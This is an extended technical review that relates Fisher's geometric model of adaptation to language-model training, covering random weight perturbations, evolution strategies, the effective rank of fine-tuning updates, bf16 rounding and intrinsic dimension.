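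The most extensive measurements are of how living bacteria respond to their surroundings. Furusawa and Kaneko reanalyzed data on more than a thousand proteins in *E. coli* grown under 20 conditions, including heat, high osmotic pressure and different foods. The changes in protein levels under one condition were strongly correlated with those under another, and the ratio between them roughly matched the ratio of the changes in growth rate.

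Part of this could follow from growth alone. A steadily growing cell must double all its components before it divides, which leaves it only one curve to move along as a given stress gets stronger. But heat and starvation could each have their own curve, as Kaneko (2024) points out in *Constructing universal Phenomenology for biological cellular systems*, so growth alone does not explain why the changes match across different kinds of stress. Evolved robustness would explain the match. The protein data are consistent with this, but they show cells adjusting within their lifetimes and do not show that evolution created the axis.

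*Prediction of Cross-Fitness for Adaptive Evolution to Different Environmental Conditions* (Sato, Furusawa and Kaneko, 2023) cites work in which the gene activity of separate lines of *E. coli* converged along shared principal components as they adapted to ethanol. The paper also analyzes the responses of *E. coli* to six antibiotics. The first principal component accounted for 63% of the variation in gene activity, but it did not predict how well bacteria that had evolved resistance to one drug would withstand another. The similarity between the full responses to the two drugs helped predict this, with a correlation of 0.70. Kaneko's review reports that predicting the changes for a larger set of antibiotics takes about seven principal components.

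The bacterial evidence therefore supports a small number of dimensions much better than a single one. The theory is also unfinished. Furusawa and Kaneko acknowledge that their hypothesis has no mathematical derivation, and Kaneko calls the argument from robustness "somewhat speculative" in a review.

### More demands, more dimensions

The simulated cells only had to grow, so Sato and colleagues evolved networks of 100 genes that had to give a particular output for each of several input signals. Networks evolved with zero to three independent signals developed the same number of dominant dimensions. Stresses that were absent during their evolution still moved the networks mainly within these dimensions.

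Le Nagard and colleagues found a similar pattern in small artificial neural networks, which they evolved by random mutation to reproduce curves of varying difficulty. Effective dimension depended more on the task than on network size, with the difficulty of the curve explaining 40% of the variance and network size 20%. Effective dimension also fell when networks that had adapted to a difficult curve then had to reproduce an easier one.

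A varied environment is not enough to create extra dimensions. When Sato and Kaneko switched their cells among five nutrient mixtures every ten generations, the cells still developed only one dominant axis. A mutation that helped in one mixture usually helped in the others, so the cells faced no trade-off. Sato and Kaneko suggest that this is why only one axis developed.

The axis still depended on the cells' history. For each of the five mixtures, cells that had evolved in that mixture alone also had a dominant axis, but these five axes were almost exactly perpendicular to each other. The axis of the cells that had been exposed to all five mixtures overlapped slightly with each of them, and together the five account for only about an eighth of its squared length.

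### When the analogy would predict one axis

With unequal mutation or selection, adaptation should follow one axis if mutations vary mostly along that axis and the population is far from its optimum, or if the fitness landscape has one long ridge and the optimum moves slowly. In either case, the axis needs a substantial component in the direction that selection favours. Otherwise the population will move along it slowly, or will first move to one side and then have to change direction.

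Past evolution produces an axis only if it involved essentially one independent demand. The new task must also be short enough, or similar enough to past ones, not to change the axis's direction, and the organism must be in good condition. Kaneko's *Dimensional reduction and adaptation-development-evolution relation in evolved biological systems* (2024) describes simulated cells that stop growing when nutrients run low. Their chemical make-up then becomes more diverse, which suggests that the low-dimensional pattern may break down.

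A pretrained language model is a poor fit for the single-demand condition, because it has to respond differently to an enormous variety of prompts. Its training minimizes a single number, the error in predicting text, but the gene networks of Sato and colleagues were also selected on a single number, their average score across all the signals. The number of independent responses those networks had to give determined their number of dimensions. This version of the analogy therefore suggests that a language model has many soft directions. Fine-tuning on a narrow task might use only a few of them, but which few would depend on the task.

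## Whether random changes to a trained network's weights do harm

Fisher's model predicts that if a network is already good at its task, most random changes to its weights will make it worse, and large changes will be worse than small ones. Testing this doesn't require identifying a dominant direction first.

### From a digit classifier to language models

Kucharavy and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on a network with about 10,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. They used John Gillespie and Orr's later form of Fisher's theory. They hid some of the digits during training and revealed them afterwards to imitate a change of environment.

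About half of all random steps improved the untrained network, and none improved the fully trained one. The share was in between when the hidden digits had just appeared. Fisher's model predicts this order because a random step is less likely to help the closer the network is to the optimum. But it is true almost by definition that no step helps at the optimum, so the meaningful evidence is the intermediate result, which comes from one very small network.

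Large language models behave differently. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to models of the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They define a model's solution density as the chance that a random perturbation ε raises its score s on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the list of original weights, and each entry of ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.001. The density rose steadily with model size for several values of m. The smallest models were near a local peak of accuracy, as a well-adapted organism would be, while the larger ones were in a valley with many better models close by.

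For some tasks, most of the perturbations helped. Fisher's model cannot produce this result, because an organism on the side of a single rounded peak never has more than an even chance of improving, no matter how small the step.

Some random changes to a pretrained model's weights can improve it on a particular task, because pretraining minimizes the average error over a mixture of text, and the best compromise can lie some distance from the best weights for any one task. Gan and Isola reproduced this effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. After the network was pretrained on many kinds of curve, some random changes to its weights made it predict straight lines well. When it was pretrained only on straight lines, it was already so good at them that no random change improved it.

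Without any pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the network's predictions, and good predictors were far away. This is compatible with the finding that half of all steps help an untrained digit classifier. Kucharavy and colleagues counted every improvement, and all of those improvements could be slight, whereas Gan and Isola were looking for a good predictor.

The perturbations that improve language models are also task-specific. Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and ranked them separately for each task. They measured disagreement as 1 minus the average correlation between these rankings, which is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Disagreement rose with model size, and perturbations that did well in mathematics could do badly in chemistry. This counts against a general axis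 of improvement, since the direction that improves the model depends on the task.

Some of the improvement comes only from better formatting. With Qwen2.5-3B, Gan and Isola took the best 50 of 3,000 perturbed models and combined their answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by vote. Of the resulting 86.7% accuracy, 19 percentage points came from putting correct answers into the required format, and about 12 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

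### The same test with a larger step

Altaf found that random changes to a network's weights can do severe harm. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights that exists as a pretrained base model and as an assistant with further training. For each weight matrix, Altaf drew a random update and scaled it to the size of the difference between the two versions. Over the whole model, that difference is 12.7% of the size of the weights.

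The real update turned the base model into an assistant and raised its GSM8K score from 59.5% to 64.5%. Random updates of the same size cut the base model's score to between 4% and 6%. One of them had exactly the same singular values as the real update and differed only in its directions. Applying a random update to the assistant cut its score to 11.9%.

(Many answers from the damaged base models ran into a length limit, but this doesn't explain the collapse. Among the answers that finished, only 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged base model.)

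Differences in model size and step size could reconcile these results with Gan and Isola's. Altaf's model is close in size to the smallest one Gan and Isola tested, where helpful perturbations are rare. Altaf's step was also larger. If a typical weight in Qwen3-0.6B is 0.02 to 0.04 in magnitude, as is ordinary for such a model, then 12.7% is noise of about 0.0025 to 0.005 per weight, compared with Gan and Isola's 0.001. On a rounded peak, harm grows with the square of the step, so this difference alone could make the harm 6 to 26 times as great.

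Other work supports the idea that step size matters. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 30 random perturbations of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The best of the 30 outperformed the original model on all three tasks, provided the noise was small enough. Altaf tested only one update size on one model, so the separate effects of model size and step size remain unknown.

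The comparison with the real update fits Fisher's model well. In that model, a longer step has to point more directly at the optimum to help. Here the real update produced a working assistant, while a random change of the same length left the model nearly useless.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the random search on 18 language models from seven families. They tried 300 perturbations of each model at several noise levels, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions, and tested these again on different questions. On GSM8K, some perturbations still helped in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected 20 passed the second test. Helpful perturbations are therefore common enough for random search to find them in most of these models, though a single round of testing overstates how common they are.

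Gröger and colleagues also searched for random perturbations that produced nine particular behaviours, such as answering in a given language. For each behaviour, they had already trained a fixed shift in the model's activations and measured how far they could rescale or rotate it before it lost half its effect. Random search succeeded 17% of the time in the quarter of model and behaviour combinations with the greatest tolerance to these changes, and never in the quarter with the least. They suggest that a random perturbation helps when it lands in the tolerant region, and that wide regions are easier to hit. This is plausible, but they measured tolerance in activations and made the perturbations in weights, and the correlation between tolerance and success was moderate, at 0.43.

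### Learning from steps that all fail

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies, which need no gradients, to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the current model, the parent, and add independent random noise to every weight of each copy.
2. Score every copy on the same task.
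3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation. This gives a standardized score Z, which is negative for copies that did worse than average.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its Z, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the parent's weights.

If εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling by σ, and α sets the size of the step, the parent's weights change by

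(α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies, whereas earlier implementations used 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million weights. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best of the gradient-based methods, which included GRPO, reached 55.1%.

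Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the method can keep improving a model even when none of the randomly changed copies beats it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 500 rounds on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies and noise of 0.001 per weight. At first, a substantial share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through training, this share fell to zero, yet the parent went on improving.

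Fisher's model predicts this decline in good copies for something that is becoming better adapted. At the start, noise had little effect on the average score and mainly spread the scores out. After 100 rounds, larger noise consistently meant lower scores. By the end of the Sudoku run, the copies typically scored several standard deviations below the parent.

The parent can improve even when every copy scores worse, because the formula does not use the parent's score. Suppose the parent scores 60 and three copies score 50, 40 and 30. The copies' standardized scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the parent moves in the direction of the first copy's noise and away from the third's. This helps if the ranking of the bad copies still indicates which directions are good.

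Dailey and colleagues checked this by applying the same 300 random directions at several sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a large size, where every copy was worse than the parent, tended to do relatively well at a small size too. This is likely because random vectors with billions of entries have almost exactly the same length. If the score falls in many directions, every copy loses about the same amount from its distance to the parent, and the remaining differences reflect the slope of the landscape.

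The averaged step is also far shorter than the perturbations that go into it. With 7 billion weights, each copy lies about 84 units from its parent. With the value of α that Dailey and colleagues used, 0.0005, the parent moves only about 7.6 units. Their mathematical model treats the landscape as a slope that curves downwards, and the expected loss from the curvature is then

- σ²T/2 for a copy;
- α²T/(2N) for the averaged step,

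where T is the total curvature over all directions. The loss is therefore 120 times smaller for the averaged step. Its movement up the slope is up to 0.0005, about half as far as a typical copy moves along the slope by chance, up or down. Averaging thus keeps much of the useful movement and removes nearly all of the harm.

Smaller noise would produce better copies, but it makes training less effective because scores vary erratically between nearly identical models. When the perturbations are tiny, this variation hides the differences between good and bad directions. In the Sudoku runs, noise of 0.0001 or 0.00025 gave more copies that beat the parent, but learning was much slower.

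These findings contradict Kucharavy and colleagues' inference that averaging helpful perturbations was probably undesirable. They based it on their digit classifier, whose helpful perturbations were as close to perpendicular as any random pair. But small helpful steps in Fisher's model are almost perpendicular too, and their slight movements towards the optimum still add up. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, with its noise scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but much less than with the weighted average.

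A population in Fisher's model does not do this averaging. It adapts only when a helpful mutation appears and spreads, and mutations that fail do not affect its later steps. Fisher's prediction about individual steps can therefore be right even when training by random steps succeeds.

The cancellation is far from complete. Dailey and colleagues calculate that the parent moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit it moves up the slope. A model's weights can evidently change a lot with little effect on its performance, so the distance they have moved is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

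### How many directions matter

The success of random search is hard to reconcile with Fisher's formula if every weight counts as a separate trait. Take the settings at the start of the Qwen2.5-7B runs, with 7 billion weights and noise of 0.001 per weight. The length of a step is

r = 0.001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 84.

The chance that a step helps is about 1 − Φ(r√n/2z), where z is the distance to the optimum. With n equal to the number of weights, r√n is 7 million. A very generous assumption is that the optimum is as far away as the point where every weight is zero. If a typical weight has a size of 0.03, z is then about 2,500 and r√n/2z is 1,400. The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by 1,400 standard deviations has more than 400,000 zeros after the decimal point, yet many of the first copies beat their parent.

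Suppose instead that only k directions affect the score, all equally. The part of the noise within those directions has length 0.001√k, and the expression in brackets becomes 0.001k/2z, where z is now the distance to the optimum within those k directions. The chance that a step helps is 16% when k is 2,000 times z.

Estimating the number of directions, k, from this requires a value for z. One of Altaf's supervised fine-tuning runs moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B a total distance of about 10. If z were also 10 here, k would be about 20,000, or one direction for every 350,000 weights. If most of that distance were irrelevant to the task and z were only 0.1, k would be 200. We cannot tell from the success rate alone whether few directions matter or the optimum is far away, but it does imply that the great majority of directions hardly matter for the task at this step size.

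Liang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning landscapes are "low-dimensional in curvature", where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along a given direction. They hypothesize that improvement depends on a small number of strongly curved directions, that nearly all other directions are almost flat, and that the number of curved directions does not grow in proportion to the model's size. If so, a random perturbation helps or harms mainly through its components in the curved directions, and any number of different perturbations can share those components. Adding more flat directions would not change the chance that a random perturbation helps.

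The test used 240 perturbations for each combination of model, task and noise level to calculate the expected gain from choosing the best of N perturbations. With noise of 0.0003 per weight, the gain levelled off when N reached about 30 to 40, and this number was no higher for larger models.

This agrees with the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the best of N draws from almost any bell-shaped distribution improves more and more slowly as N grows. The lack of dependence on model size may also have a simpler explanation, since half of all random steps on a slope with no curvature go uphill, whatever the number of dimensions. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvatures.

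Liang and colleagues also point to training runs, under both evolution strategies and GRPO, in which the score rises, peaks and then falls. They reproduced this pattern in a simplified landscape with 16 strongly curved directions and 112 weakly curved ones. The model first makes rapid gains in the strongly curved directions, while random movement builds up slowly in the weakly curved ones and eventually lowers the score by more than the remaining gains raise it. Random movement in almost flat directions can therefore do harm over a long run. The simplified landscape shows that unequal curvature is enough to cause the pattern, but they note that other features of real landscapes could contribute to it.

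Even if the hypothesis is right, the landscape may curve in more than one direction. Liang and colleagues say that low-dimensional curvature does not imply a unique direction of improvement, and the failures late in the Sudoku run suggest that there are several. Dailey and colleagues' model includes an effective dimension, calculated from the curvatures as biologists calculate it from the eigenvalues of M or G. Their equations imply that if the average copy falls short of its parent by x standard deviations of the copies' scores, the effective dimension is at least 2x². A shortfall of two standard deviations therefore requires at least 8 directions, and three requires at least 18. If the landscape curved in only one direction, the average shortfall could not exceed about 0.7 standard deviations, because many copies would, by chance, barely move in that direction and would score about as well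 as their parent.

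## How many directions a weight update uses

Even if only a small share of the directions in a model's weights matter for a task, training could move the weights in many more. Reading (c) is that each matrix's update ΔW is close to rank 1. Published measurements seem to conflict on this, mostly because researchers use different measures. Some describe updates as nearly full rank, while others describe a few dominant directions.

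### Five measures of rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. By this definition, almost every real update has full rank, because training changes the weights at least slightly in every direction. Researchers therefore use less strict measures, and Altaf compares five. Some of them use a direction's energy, which is its singular value squared.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest one, σ₁.
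- The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is a singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it is k.
- The participation ratio is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁².

The last two are the biologists' measures of effective dimension, computed from squared singular values instead of eigenvalues. The stable rank equals 1 divided by the strongest direction's share of the energy, so an update with a stable rank of 2 has half its energy in that direction.

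Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Its total energy is 199, and the strongest direction holds 100 of that. The threshold count is 100, the entropy effective rank is 88, the energy rank is 81, the participation ratio is 3.9 and the stable rank is 2.0. All five figures are correct, because the matrix acts in 100 directions and one of them holds about half the energy.

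### Comparison with a random matrix

Even a matrix of random numbers has some directions that are stronger than others. If its m × n entries are independent draws from one normal distribution, its stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²,

which for a square matrix is a quarter of full rank. A random 100 × 100 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 25. The matrix in the example, at 2.0, is far more concentrated than that, but its threshold count of 100 is about what a random matrix would give.

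Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, updating every weight matrix except those that handle the vocabulary. The SFT runs went through the instruction data three times, with just under two million tokens (word fragments) per pass. As a noise baseline, Altaf subtracted one randomly initialised, untrained copy of the model from another. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B as percentages of full rank.

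| Measure | SFT update | Noise baseline | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97% | 99.6% | 98% |
| Entropy effective rank | 82% | 93% | 85% |
| Energy rank | 54% | 72% | 59% |
| Participation ratio | 38% | 75% | 54% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. A single outlier doesn't explain the low stable rank, because when the strongest direction is removed from both, the update's stable rank is still only 12.6%, against 44.0% for noise. By the threshold count, however, the update is almost indistinguishable from noise, and Altaf at first concluded that it was indistinguishable.

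An update can therefore be both high rank and concentrated, with some strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Measures that count directions come out high because they include the tail. The stable rank comes out low because it depends on how far the strongest direction stands out. Although each direction in the tail is weak, together they can hold most of the update's energy. In the released assistant version of Qwen3-0.6B, roughly the weakest seven-eighths of the directions hold 59% of it.

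Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, found the same structure in a fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights. In the one matrix they examined closely, 30 of the update's 3,072 singular values were above a standard statistical threshold for separating signal from noise. The distribution of all the singular values matched the one expected from noise by 93.1%, where 100% means identical. That score counts every singular value equally, so the 30 outliers can lower it by only about one point. Without them, the match was 94.0%.

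The idea that full fine-tuning is high rank draws heavily on an earlier study. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion further tokens of code. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains an added update of fixed low rank. After 0.25 billion tokens of full training, holding 90% of the update's energy already took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA update has. The number rose with further training.

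Biderman and colleagues' detailed example is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The pretrained matrix needed about 2,000 directions, and the update had a similar spectrum. But a random matrix of that shape would need about 2,090, so the energy rank hardly distinguishes either of them from noise. They noticed this resemblance too, and reported that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum like the fine-tuned matrix's. They also warned that they had analysed only continued pretraining, and that low-rank solutions might exist even if full fine-tuning does not usually find them.

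Comparing the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning reveals even less than measuring the update. *GRRR* (2026) covers 42 stages of further training and reports that the singular values of the weights hardly change, even when the models behave differently. The stable rank of the pretrained weights was typically between 109 and 184. In one family of models, SFT alone and SFT followed by GRPO each lowered it by only 0.60.

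The small change in the entropy effective rank of the weights does not show how deeply such training alters them. Altaf found that a random update of the same size also leaves this rank within 0.5% of its original value, and updates of this kind ruined Qwen3-0.6B in the test described earlier. The real updates changed the rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so fine-tuning does alter the weights in a structured way.

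### Released models and rounding errors

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models. Seven pair a pretrained model with its assistant version, and these models have 135 million to 8 billion weights. Three pair successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a model with public training data, and three pair a specialist in code or mathematics with the general model it came from. The threshold count was 91–99% of full rank in every pair, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model, the stable rank was about 4.5 times lower. The average matrix in each pair had 22 to 243 singular values above the largest expected in a random matrix of the same size.

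A low stable rank in the difference between two models does not even show that one descends from the other. The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B descends from a less prominent checkpoint and is unrelated to the main release of the pretrained model. The weights of those two models have a cosine of 0.00. Their difference still had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, very close to the stable rank of the real update. Trained weights are far from random, so almost any difference between two trained models will look concentrated compared with noise.

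Rounding can also erase small weight changes. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.03, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding less than half that amount to a stored weight leaves it unchanged.

If training works on bf16 weights, small changes are rounded away at every step and never accumulate. This happened in Altaf's first round of runs, in which 77–98% of the weights never changed and the measured update was an artefact. For the results above, Altaf kept the weights in 32-bit precision and confirmed that nearly all of them had moved. Converting the weights to bf16 only at the end loses less information, because small changes have had time to add up, but rounding errors in the saved copy still add many weak directions to the measured update.

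To estimate the effect of rounding, Altaf simulated the errors and counted the directions in each update that were stronger than any produced by rounding alone. In nine of the pairs, 91–100% of the directions exceeded that level. The share was 78% for the assistant version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13% for the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 and 3% for its reinforcement learning stage. Both OLMo stages changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size. They also have the lowest stable ranks of the thirteen pairs, which Altaf attributes to a few real directions on top of rounding errors. Excluding these two stages, the stable ranks are at most about nine times lower than that of noise.

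### Sparse updates that are nearly full rank

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged, but its updates can still use nearly every available direction. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6–15% in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the four models whose updates they tested for rank, the rank averaged 99.2–99.8% of the maximum.

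A weight update can be both sparse and full rank, because sparsity depends on how many individual weights change, while rank is the number of independent patterns those changes form. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% zeros but has 1,000 equally strong directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices. When they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the model did at least as well on their tests, and more than 90% of its weights ended up the same as after full training.

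However, much of this sparsity comes from the number format. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights in their most extreme model falls from 96% to 72%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to bf16 and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6–18.8% after SFT.

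Nearly every weight moves during training. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stay the same. The learning rate in such training is typically about 0.000003, and a weight moves by roughly that much per step, so a weight near 0.03 would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion weights, an update changed all but 0.54% of the 32-bit weights.

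Zhu and colleagues confirmed the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, which removed most of the sparsity. They do not think rounding explains everything, because the visible changes tend to fall in the same parts of a matrix across runs.

The share of weights that change also depends on the training data. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Rounding would help to explain this, since it can erase small changes, and a model needs only small changes to learn from text it already finds likely.

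Near-full rank figures such as 99% are poor evidence that reinforcement learning itself uses almost every direction. Mukherjee and colleagues measured stored bf16 weights and gave no noise baseline, and a random matrix would also score close to 100%. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2, the threshold count was 92% of full rank, but only 3% of the directions were clearly stronger than rounding error.

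### What the shape reveals about the training

The concentration of an update would be more useful to a monitor if harmful or unusual training produced a distinctive degree of it. To test whether instruction training does, Altaf repeated the runs with the same model, optimizer settings and number of tokens on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article shuffled. These runs are close to a baseline for ordinary fine-tuning, because training on these texts doesn't teach a model to follow instructions.

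Altaf also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In a control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. The table shows the stable rank as a percentage of full rank, and then the strongest direction's share of the energy.

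| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 9.7%; 4.2% | 2.5%; 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3%; 4.0% | 2.0%; 9.6% |
| Python code | 9.4%; 3.8% | 3.4%; 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2%; 9.0% | 0.9%; 21.0% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 5.3%; 5.8% | not tested |
| Half-swapped pairs | 5.5%; 5.7% | not tested |
| Noise baseline | 43.6%; 0.6% | 35.4%; 0.5% |

Instruction training does not stand out in either model. On SmolLM2, updates differ more between data sets than between repeated runs, so the data does affect their shape, but the instruction update lies between those for Wikipedia and code. The runs also differed in more than their data. For instance, SFT penalised errors only in the answers, and the code runs took fewer training steps. When Altaf gave the code runs as many steps as SFT, their updates became less concentrated and moved further from the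 SFT result.

The preference control is more striking. After training on the real pairs, the model favoured the better answer in 65% of new pairs, and in 74% when Altaf repeated the run. After training on the half-swapped pairs, it did so in 51%, which is chance. The updates nevertheless had almost the same shape, so very little of the concentration came from learning the preferences. (Altaf ran this comparison on only one small model, and the preference training was fairly weak.)

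Scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates in both models, although a model can learn little from it beyond which words are common. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions mainly push the model towards frequent words. They partly do in the later layers, but so do those of the SFT and code updates, so the higher concentration for scrambled text remains unexplained. A monitor that treated concentration as a warning sign would have flagged scrambled text ahead of everything else in the table.

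The number of directions also depends on which layers are trained. *Behemoth* (2026) describes fully fine-tuning a small model to change a single fact. Fewer than 40 of the 256 possible directions captured 95% of the update, especially in the layers' feed-forward parts. Fine-tuning only some of the layers reduced the number further, in some cases tenfold.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also affect how many directions an update uses. Altaf used a version of AdamW, a common choice. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) explains that another optimizer, Muon, makes all the singular values of each training step equal. Such steps could still add up to a concentrated update if they repeatedly favoured the same direction, but they might not produce the pattern Altaf measured. Muon is less common in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

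### How close the updates come to rank 1

An update of exactly rank 1 has a stable rank of 1. In Altaf's SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the percentages convert to averages of about 8 to about 125 directions, depending on the type of matrix. The average is lowest for the key matrices, which help determine which earlier words the model uses. In these matrices, the strongest direction holds roughly an eighth of the energy. In the "down" matrices, which write a layer's feed-forward output to the residual stream, it holds about 1%.

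The strongest direction's share can look larger depending on how a report calculates it. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) divides the largest singular value, unsquared, by the square root of the total energy, so a direction with 4.2% of the energy has a share of about 20%. By this measure and two others, SFT gave the most concentrated updates of the training methods the paper compares.

Reinforcement learning and preference training also leave a long tail of weaker directions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* describes updates whose largest singular value stands out clearly. The next few fall off quickly and the rest decline slowly, but the directions after the first together hold almost all of the energy. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked how the distribution of singular values changed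 during training, using LoRA updates with at most 64 directions. In their main DPO run, the entropy effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training, then rose slightly to end at 42.0. The strongest directions grew relative to the others, but the update did not collapse onto them. Both the strong leading directions and the lasting tail appeared in all 12 combinations of model, training method and data they examined.

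Reading (c) therefore fails as a claim about size. The updates have a few strong directions, or a few dozen in a large matrix, and a long tail of weaker ones, and no single direction holds most of the change. Even in Altaf's own most concentrated run, which used scrambled text, the strongest direction held only about a fifth of the energy. This does not rule out "Rank-1 Dominance", because a direction with a small share of the energy could account for a large share of what the model learned.

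## How few directions are enough to carry what was learned

A weight update can spread over thousands of directions even when a handful would have been enough. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Training can succeed when a developer confines it to a few dimensions.
- Training without such a limit uses only a few directions anyway.
- Training without such a limit uses many directions, but a few of them carry most of what the model learned.

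Measured updates have a long tail of weak directions, which shows that training uses many directions when it isn't confined to a limited set. There is good evidence that training can also succeed when it is confined. The claim that a few directions carry the useful effect rests mostly on one result in reinforcement learning, which is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Training in a random subspace

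Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They froze a pretrained model's weights and trained only a short list of new numbers, v, which a fixed random map P turned into changes to all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(v),

where θ₀ is the list of original weights. They then looked for the shortest v that reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Its length is the task's intrinsic dimension.

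RoBERTa-Large, an early language model with about 355 million weights, learned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing when training adjusted only 207 numbers. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, and the count needed for a task, called its intrinsic dimension, fell as pretraining went on. These counts are for reaching 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, which is a lenient target. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%, and on a yes-or-no task a model that always gives the more common answer already scores at least 50%.

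The random map is fixed before training begins, so its directions have nothing to do with the task. In a space of 355 million dimensions, two random 207-dimensional subspaces are almost perpendicular, with every vector in one within about a tenth of a degree of a right angle to every vector in the other. Two people could therefore fine-tune the same model for the same task in different subspaces, and both could succeed with nearly perpendicular updates. If success required moving the weights mainly along one special direction, training in a random subspace would almost always fail, because the closest vector in the subspace would typically be 89.96 degrees away from that direction.

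The experiments are evidence against a direction that successful updates must mostly follow, but they don't rule out a few sensitive directions that all successful updates share to a slight degree. Every random subspace contains a slight component of any given direction. An update can therefore move one unit along that direction by moving about 1,300 units within the subspace, and if most other directions are nearly flat, the extra movement barely changes the loss.

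*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extends the point to reinforcement learning. Training only a random selection of a model's weights worked as well as training all of them, and a vast number of different selections would work. If two selections have no weights in common, their updates are exactly perpendicular. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning is free to change any weight, it tends to change overlapping sets of weights, even with different data or algorithms. Training could evidently use weights other than the ones it usually changes.

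### LoRA and its smallest versions

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets training choose the directions but limits their number. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the added update is the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

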